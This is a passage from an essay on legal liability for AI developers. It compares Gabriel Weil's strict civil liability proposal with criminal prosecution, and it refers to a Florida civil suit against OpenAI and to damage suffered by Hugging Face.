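Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. According to Slabe, Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, for which the law already imposes strict civil liability. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, even if he locked the cage. Victims would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew, and the company would not be convicted of a crime for an accident it could not reasonably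 have prevented.

Strict civil liability also gives companies a reason to look for precautions that a court might not think of. Suppose a laboratory could spend $2 million on better isolation to remove a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage. Without it, the laboratory's expected liability is $5 million, so the isolation is worth buying even if no other laboratory has it. But a laboratory with only $10 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $1 million and the isolation costs more than it saves. Weil has suggested compulsory insurance and punitive damages for harms too large for a developer to pay for.

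Civil liability also normally depends on a victim who is willing to sue. According to Slabe, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which was a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A public prosecutor has no such commercial reason to stay friendly with OpenAI. A court might also order a convicted company to withdraw a model, or put the company on supervised probation, which damages alone would not achieve.

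Civil law offers some of these advantages too. In Florida's civil suit against OpenAI, Uthmeier has asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models until it adds safety measures. A state attorney general can bring a civil suit even if the victim does not want one. Criminal law mainly adds the public condemnation that comes with a conviction, which is the best reason to reserve convictions for companies that were careless. Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's proposal, and a legislature could adopt both. OpenAI would then have to pay for the damage to Hugging Face however careful it had been, but a court could convict it only if it failed to prove that its precautions were reasonable.
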